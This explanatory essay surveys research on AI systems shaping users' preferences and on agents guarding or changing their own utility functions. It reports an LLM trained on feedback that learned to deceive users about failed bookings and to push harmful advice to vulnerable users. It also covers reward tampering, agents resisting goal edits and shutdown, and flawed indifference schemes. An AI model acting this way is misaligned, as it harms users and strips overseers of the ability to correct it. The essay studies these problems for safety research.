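These examples show what would be optimal for a system that knows exactly how people change. Whether training produces such behaviour is an empirical question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. Before training, the model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to encourage drug use by users who wanted encouragement, and to say that it had booked a flight when the booking tool had failed.

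In one version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful advice only to them, while continuing to treat the others well. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little for the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it unexpectedly began talking users out of travelling, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

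Most of this is evidence that training can exploit people's existing preferences, not that it changes them. The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so the model couldn't benefit later from having changed the user. The closest match to Bob is a setting in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Users who did it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. But Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to react this way and admit that the setting is unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm when they lengthened the horizon to up to ten steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

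*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test with real users. A company trained two versions of a chatbot to win more "Love" reactions, one with moderate emphasis on this goal and one with strong emphasis. It compared them with the original, using at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version received 9.7% more Love reactions and the strong version 28% more, but the strong version also learned to game its reward. The largest increases came in emotional conversations, such as role-play and companionship. The experiment measured only reactions, so we can't tell whether the users' preferences changed or the chatbot became more likeable. To find out, a company would have to follow users over time and compare them with people who used a different version.

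### Capping how far and how fast preferences move

Kanwal and Tran don't think any system that people use regularly can avoid influencing them. They propose to limit influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀] )

where d is some measure of distance. The system may then pursue its estimate of the person's well-being as long as the sum of the gaps over time stays within a budget B and no single gap exceeds a limit δ. The baseline needn't be inaction. For an educational system, it could be what a human tutor would do.

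Kanwal and Tran intend the budget to limit the total change and δ to limit its speed, but the formulas don't quite do this. Suppose a video service moves a user's preference for short videos by 0.02 a day for ten days, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then stops, while the baseline stays fixed. If δ is 0.05, the service breaks the limit on the third day, when the gap between her preference and the baseline reaches 0.06, although it never moved her by more than 0.02 in a day. The budget also keeps running down after the influence has stopped. The gaps add up to 1.1 over the ten days, and each later day adds another 0.2. If B is 3, the service exceeds it on the twentieth day, unless it moves her back. It would be better to limit speed by capping the gap's daily growth, and total change by capping the gap's size at the end.

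Using expected preferences leaves another loophole. If a political chatbot has an even chance of moving a person far to the left or equally far to the right, her expected position doesn't change. The measured gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up an extremist. Comparing the full range of positions she might reach, instead of the average, would close the loophole.

These faults are repairable, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch with many details left open, including the distance measure, the budget and the baseline. The harder problem is that a cap treats all changes of the same size alike. A tight one stops a good teacher as well as a manipulative advertiser, and a loose one permits both. For this reason Kanwal and Tran add four further requirements:

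- The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- The system should not add to the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second requirement has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses what happened to him.

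### When serving people's past values holds them back

A system can affect people's values without any incentive to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person has values V, her assistant has a model M of those values, and the norms of society have a position E. Leaving out the influence of other people and random exploration, these change over time according to

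dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its model of her with strength α, and experience pulls her towards society's norms with strength w. The assistant updates its model at rate λ, but the model is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls her towards her past self.

If norms move at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails behind them by

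v(α + λ) / (λw)

With λ at 0.1, w at 0.05 and norms moving by v = 0.002 a step, she trails the norms by 0.04 if the assistant has no influence on her, by 0.08 if α is 0.1 and by 0.24 if α is 0.5. The distance between her values and the assistant's model of them is v/λ, or 0.02, in all three cases. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it seems to misjudge their values, so she keeps using it about 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

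The effect is larger if norms also follow what people value. Suppose norms respond to people's average values as strongly as people respond to norms. Without influence from assistants, norms change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. If α equals λ, they change at a third of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowing of both people and institutions double stagnation. In their simulations, an assistant does less harm if it learns faster and if its influence weakens when the user falls behind.

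The conclusion that influence is harmful depends on the model's assumptions that the assistant can pull people only towards their past and that the current norms are by definition the best values for people to have. If norms moved in a bad direction, the same delay would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty, but their remedy requires the assistant to know where people's values ought to be. The model is more useful as a warning about systems that serve a person's earlier preferences. A system with a slightly outdated picture of the user and enough influence over her will produce lock-in even without planning it.

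### Which changes are legitimate

Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's example with a mathematically identical one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only the scores and probabilities can give both answers, so the model must be missing whatever makes one change legitimate and the other not.

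One response is that systems should avoid influence wherever they can. Bob's approval after the change can't justify the change, because the change produced the approval. Companies also have commercial reasons to influence people in ways that don't benefit those people, and they could easily describe profitable influence as help. Even Diana's case is unclear, because she may have a good reason to rest, and a trainer that overrules her because she will thank it later is being paternalistic.

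One argument for allowing influence is that teaching and therapy are meant to change people. A music teacher who left her pupils' tastes unchanged would have failed. Kanwal and Tran add that existing preferences aren't always a good standard, because they may come from addiction, misinformation or discrimination. A system that preserves such preferences helps to preserve their causes too.

AI systems already have some influence of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's example, and a strict rule against influence would forbid such conversations.

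A more promising approach is to judge a change by how it comes about. Keswani and colleagues favour following changes that come from deliberation, and argue that ignoring them would damage the user's trust. Kanwal and Tran's rule against adding to factual errors distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's fairly well, because conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. But the rule doesn't help with the poet, who can know every fact about a poet's life and still prefer that life before he starts it and dislike it afterwards.

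Consent is another possible test. Someone who signs up for a philosophy course accepts that it may change her values, whereas Bob never accepted anything similar. But consent can conflict with later wishes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who is in poor health and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Like Ulysses, she asked in advance to be restrained, but she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The assistant could refuse, obey or try to soothe her worries about her health. If it maximises her later satisfaction, it may well try to soothe her.

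The model can't express Alice's consent directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring those changes too. A person could then rate becoming a poet separately from being one, or object to being flattered into a change she would have accepted if persuaded by reasons. But her views about which changes are acceptable can also change, and a system could influence those views too.

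Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will settle these cases. They hope for systems that make acceptable compromises, as people usually do when they help a friend whose goals are changing. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a friend who misjudges what is good for someone affects one life and usually hears about it, while a popular assistant could make the same mistake with millions of people and leave them satisfied with the result.

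## Whether a learning system should let its own utility change

A system's utility function can also change, either because engineers correct it or because the system rewrites its own code. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argue in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that an agent that understands the world poorly can do better if experience changes what it values. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a capable AI system will almost always try to keep the utility function it has.

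### A manager who comes to value labour

Cohen and Axelrod imagine a factory manager who divides working hours between production and maintenance, and wants as much output as possible. If she assigns x units of labour to production, she believes that output will be

ŷ = −x² + b̂x

where b̂ is a number she estimates from past results. The true output is

y = −x² + bx + c

where c is negative because people steal from the factory, which she doesn't know. After each period, she works out the value of b̂ that would explain the latest output, which is y/x + x. She then assigns b̂/2 units of labour, the amount that maximises her predicted output.

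Suppose that b is 10 and c is −8. If she starts with 8 units of labour, output is 8, so she estimates b̂ at 9 and assigns 4.5 units next. That produces 16.75, which lowers her estimate to about 8.2 and her labour to 4.1. She eventually settles at 4 units, with an estimate of 8. She then predicts an output of −16 + 32 = 16 and gets exactly that, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake, although 5 units would produce 17.

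Suppose she also values each unit of production labour at w for its own sake. She then assigns (b̂ + w)/2 units. If w is 1.6, she settles at 5 units, where b̂ is 8.4, and output rises to 17. Her liking for labour exactly offsets the error in her model. Cohen and Axelrod judge her by output alone, because counting her enjoyment of labour would make it too easy to show an improvement.

She doesn't need to know the right value of w in advance. In their illustrative rule, she adjusts it when results surprise her:

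w_{t+1} = w_t + [ (x_t − x_{t−1}) / |x_t| ] × [ D_t / x_t ]

D_t is the surprise, her actual utility minus her expected utility. She comes to value labour more if she used more of it and did better than expected, or used less and did worse. For example, when she cuts labour from 8 units to 4.5, she expects an output of 20.25 but gets 16.75. The surprise is −3.5, so w rises from 0 to about 0.6. She then settles at about 4.4 units, with an output of 16.6.

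In this model, the surprise is proportional to the change in labour, so w stops moving once labour settles. The rule always moves w in the right direction, but it can overshoot. If the manager starts with 12 units of labour, w ends up at about 1.65 and output is almost 17. If she starts with 20, w ends up at about 4.1 and output is only 15, less than if her utility had never changed. Convergence isn't guaranteed either. A manager who starts with less than 1 unit and keeps w at 0 will cut labour further each period until the formula gives a negative amount.

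Better beliefs would also solve her problem. If she suspected a fixed loss, she could use the first two results, 8 and 16.75, to work out that b is 10 and c is −8. She would then assign 5 units without valuing labour. The argument for changing her utility therefore holds only if she cannot find or use the right model.

### From checkers to designed rewards

Cohen and Axelrod drew on Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. The program scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It compared this score with one obtained by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights when the two differed. The program's goal was always to win, and experience changed only the weights it gave to features of a position. The factory manager similarly comes to value labour, but the test of her success is still output.

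Designers of learning systems can choose such values deliberately. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis separate the designer's goal from the reward the system maximises, and show that a system with limited abilities can serve the designer better if the two differ. Suppose a designer wants a robot to find a charging station four rooms away, but the robot can plan only one room ahead. A reward of 10 for reaching the station would not help it choose a direction. Adding an intrinsic reward of 1 for entering each new room would make it explore until the station is within range. But if the intrinsic reward were 20, the robot would pass the station to enter another new room.

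Enjoyment may play the same role in animals. An animal can't calculate how a meal will affect its chances of having offspring, but it eats because it likes food. In all these cases, the extra value is useful because the agent can't work out what the final goal requires.

### Why an agent would protect its utility function

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. Someone offers to make it value checkers too. Suppose it now wins 100 games of chess a month, and with the new utility function it would win 60 games of chess and 40 of checkers. The new function gives this a score of 100, but the robot, like Ulysses, has to judge its future conduct by what it values now. Its present function gives a score of only 60, so it should refuse.

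This argument applies even without a special desire for self-preservation, because any goal that a system can pursue over time is usually easier to achieve if the system keeps pursuing it. But the system must predict how a new utility function would change its behaviour, and judge that behaviour by the old one.

Omohundro accepts that a system might agree to a change if refusing would be worse by its present goals. If the robot will win no games at all should its owner unplug it, and there is a probability p that the owner will do so if it refuses, refusing is worth 100(1 − p). It should accept the new function if p is above 0.4. In the earlier talk, Omohundro gives three further exceptions:

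- A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for having a different function stored in its memory.
- The function might take up so much storage that deleting parts the system never expects to use would be worthwhile.
- A system might adopt a taste for revenge, and let others see it, to deter them from attacking.

The last case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is a form of self-binding. Retaliating after an attack uses resources, so a system without a taste for revenge might not do it, and its enemies would know this.

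An agent that protects its goals needn't resist every edit to them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that builds petrol cars, which its reward function values at 2 each. If an edit raises the reward for new electric cars to less than 2, the agent will still build petrol cars, so it has no reason to object. If the edit raises the reward to exactly 2, the edited agent might build either kind. That lowers the expected score under the original function, so the agent prevents the edit. It would also have reason to block physical accidents that might corrupt the function.

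### Three ways to value a change in oneself

Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how its designer defines the value of a future action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three definitions. One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

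Suppose the program has ten games left. A win scores 1 by the original function, and every game scores 1 by the new one. The program wins 60% of games when it tries, but with the new function it would win only 10% because it would have no reason to play well.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score future games | How it expects to play after the change | Value of keeping the old function | Value of changing it | Decision |
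|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | Its present one | As well as now | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Badly | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent makes the same calculation as the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, except that it changes its own scores instead of a person's. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. In the worst case, the agent would then act only to keep itself running and receiving its scores. In a milder case, it might be indifferent to being switched off.

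The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that it will go on playing well even if its utility function changes, so it is indifferent between changing the function and keeping it. It doesn't seek the change but may make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers are likely to build this kind of agent if they assume a system's actions affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent refuses the change because it correctly predicts that it would then win once instead of six times. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, in any situation it reaches. Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues' stronger result rules out harmful changes even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The agent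 can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its calculations, so the designer needn't penalise self-modification.

The proof doesn't cover every way of cheating. A realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but it might tamper with the board program to make it report wins that never happened. Omohundro makes a related point about a robot that stores its number of wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win real games.

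### Why learning is different from replacing the goal

A realistic agent has a reason to stop learning when its designer plans to replace its provisional utility function as the agent learns, even if nobody makes a mistake in its code. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

Suppose an assistant serves drinks to a user who probably prefers tea. Its utility function assigns 1 to each cup of tea and 0 to each cup of coffee, and its designer will swap the values if the user turns out to prefer coffee. Under its current function, the assistant expects to score 10 over ten drinks if the function stays the same and 0 if the designer changes it, so it should avoid finding out which drink the user prefers.

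The designer can avoid this by using an adaptive utility. The assistant then gets 1 point each time it serves the drink the user prefers, and it starts with a 60% probability that she prefers tea. If it never learns her preference, its expected score from serving tea ten times is 6. If it learns her preference before serving anything, it can score 10. Learning changes its estimates of the value of tea and coffee but not its underlying goal, so it has an incentive to learn.

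This works only if the designer has correctly specified what the assistant is supposed to learn. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that learns what gives people the most internal satisfaction. The system's designers assume they can correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. But it might learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and still resist when the designers try to stop it drugging them. Learning more about satisfaction can't correct the designers' mistake of making satisfaction the goal.

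### Agents that can't judge their own changes

The factory manager poses a different problem for the argument that an agent should protect its utility function. Suppose she has settled at 4 units of labour and someone offers to make her value labour at 1.6 a unit. She still believes that output from x units of labour is −x² + 8x. If she accepted, she would next assign (8 + 1.6)/2 = 4.8 units, which she predicts would reduce output from 16 to 15.36, so a realistic agent would refuse. But output would actually rise to 16.96, and then to 17 as she adjusted.

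The manager is right to judge the offer by her present goal, output, but the model she uses to predict the result is wrong. If the person offering the change understands the factory better than she does, she would do better to trust that person than her own calculation. The two positions therefore agree about what the manager should want but disagree about who can tell whether changing her will help.

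Limited understanding also makes self-modification more dangerous. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the reassuring result for realistic agents fails if their rationality is limited. They consider agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have values slightly different from human ones, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future wrongly. Such an agent may gradually drift from goals it originally shared with people, and its performance can decline exponentially. For example, if each modification reduced performance by 2%, fifty would reduce it by about 64%.

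This is a reason for caution about rules like Cohen and Axelrod's. Their manager changes one number, and an observer can check her output against a known maximum. A system that repeatedly rewrites many of its values, using a rule already affected by its earlier errors, has no such check unless the designer supplies one.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

A designer who may need to correct a system's goal would benefit if the system neither resisted nor encouraged the correction. A fixed reward for accepting it won't usually achieve this. Suppose the system expects a utility of 100 by its present utility function if nobody changes it, and 60 by the new one if someone does. With no extra reward, it has a reason to prevent the change, and with an extra reward of 50, it has a reason to cause it. Only a reward of exactly 40 makes it indifferent, and the required amount will change as the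 system's prospects change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposes adjusting the utility function automatically so that the two cases always have the same expected value. The designer doesn't need to understand the system's goals in detail to do this. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a change from a reward function R to another, R′. At the moment of change, the system receives a compensating reward

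C = V*(R) − V(R′)

Here V*(R) is the most the system could have expected from then on if it had kept R, and V(R′) is what it now expects from R′. In the example, C is 100 − 60 = 40. If the system expected 150 from R′, C would be −50. Either way, its expected total after the change is 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the system will maximise R as well as it can before the change, and R′ afterwards.

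Their example is a robot at a concert that first gives wristbands to adults at the entrance and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. It loses 1 each time it asks for identification or a human checker corrects one of its mistakes. The checker corrects 1% of the mistakes. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, it expects about 0.5 per guest. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can serve more drinks. With the compensating reward, the robot no longer benefits from handing out extra wristbands, because the compensation cancels what it would gain from them at the bar.

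It is easy to choose the wrong amount of compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a system that reaches a shutdown button and receives as compensation whatever it would expect to earn from that point on. Suppose that amount is 20, but the system could earn 50 by taking a route that avoids the button. It would still avoid the button, so the compensation should be 50 instead of 20.

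Even with the right amount of compensation, the method has several known flaws. One is that the system acts as though the change will never happen. Soares and colleagues describe a system that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If someone presses a button, the system's utility function changes to one that values shutting down, and it receives compensation equal to what it would expect if nobody had pressed the button. If the system only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the system would expect 10 in that case. The compensation after tails would therefore also be 10, and building the arm would raise the system's expected utility from 5 to 10 without making heads more likely.

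The system also has no reason to prepare for the change. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. One version stops the machines safely when someone presses the button, but produces 1 unit less output than a version that ignores the button. The shutdown function assigns −1,000 to machines that keep running. The system still chooses the version that ignores the button, because the compensation will make up for the −1,000 but not for the lost unit of output. Soares and colleagues think this flaw is harder to repair than the problem with the coin, because it follows from the compensation itself.

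Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the system also loses nothing by deleting the compensation rule. They suggest making the compensation slightly larger by subtracting, for example, only 99% of what the system expects from R′. In the first example, this would raise C from 40 to 40.6. Armstrong had already warned that a system that improves itself might undermine its indifference in other ways, for instance by changing its utilities in situations that the rule doesn't cover.

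Soares and colleagues list five requirements for a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, should build only successors that also obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. None of the methods they examined met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) still uses them to define a system that accepts correction.

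### Giving the future utility a share of the decision

Another approach is Pettigrew's method for weighing a person's present and future values. Goldstein applies it to a system that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its utility function, it will make 500 more. If it lets people change the function, it will make 500 staples instead and value each staple at 10.

Under the system's present utility function, keeping that function is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 500, so a standard agent would refuse the change. Under the new function, the staples are worth 5,000. If both functions get equal weight, changing is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so the system should accept the change.

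This result depends entirely on valuing each staple at 10. If staples were worth 1 each, both functions would value the change at 500 and the system would refuse at any weight. Designers must therefore offer a new function that assigns higher numbers, which Goldstein calls sweetening. But the system then has a reason to seek any function that is easy to satisfy. It might spend its time trying to value paperclips at 10 each, or persuading people to make this change for it.

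Goldstein considers giving less weight to functions with inflated numbers, as Pettigrew gives less weight to selves that differ greatly from the present one. In the example, the system is indifferent if the new function gets a weight of 1/9, since (8/9) × 500 + (1/9) × 5,000 = 1,000. It seeks the change if the weight is higher and resists it if the weight is lower. The designer has to find this weight again for each new function, which makes the method look much like utility indifference. A common scale for the two functions would help, but paperclips and staples don't have one.

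### What tests of language models have found

Arguments about protecting a utility function apply to a language model only if it has something like a stable utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this by repeatedly asking models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitting a utility function to the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, with fewer preference cycles like those in the money pump.

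Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about possible reversals of their own future preferences. Larger models were less willing to accept big reversals, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But the questions were hypothetical, and the models may have been repeating what people write about such choices. They also showed that further training could move a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A model's values therefore aren't necessarily hard to change, even if it states a preference for keeping them.

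Other tests showed less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined surveys that aim to measure models' cultural values. The answers varied greatly with question format, and a model's position on some values poorly predicted its position on others. These findings can be compatible with the coherent utility functions in the first study. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time in one format, averaging its answers can produce a clear ranking, even if a different format would reverse it.

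In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung asked models which topics they preferred, then let them choose between topics while moving through a virtual environment. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, more closely in some models than in others. But their answers to a questionnaire about well-being were inconsistent when the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning.

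All three studies used models that are now well behind the strongest systems, so their results are a poor guide to how stable current models' preferences are. A better test of whether a model protects its preferences would first check that they survive changes of wording, then offer to change them in a way that has real consequences for a task. If the preferences reverse whenever the wording changes, the model's objection to a new utility function may be just as unstable.
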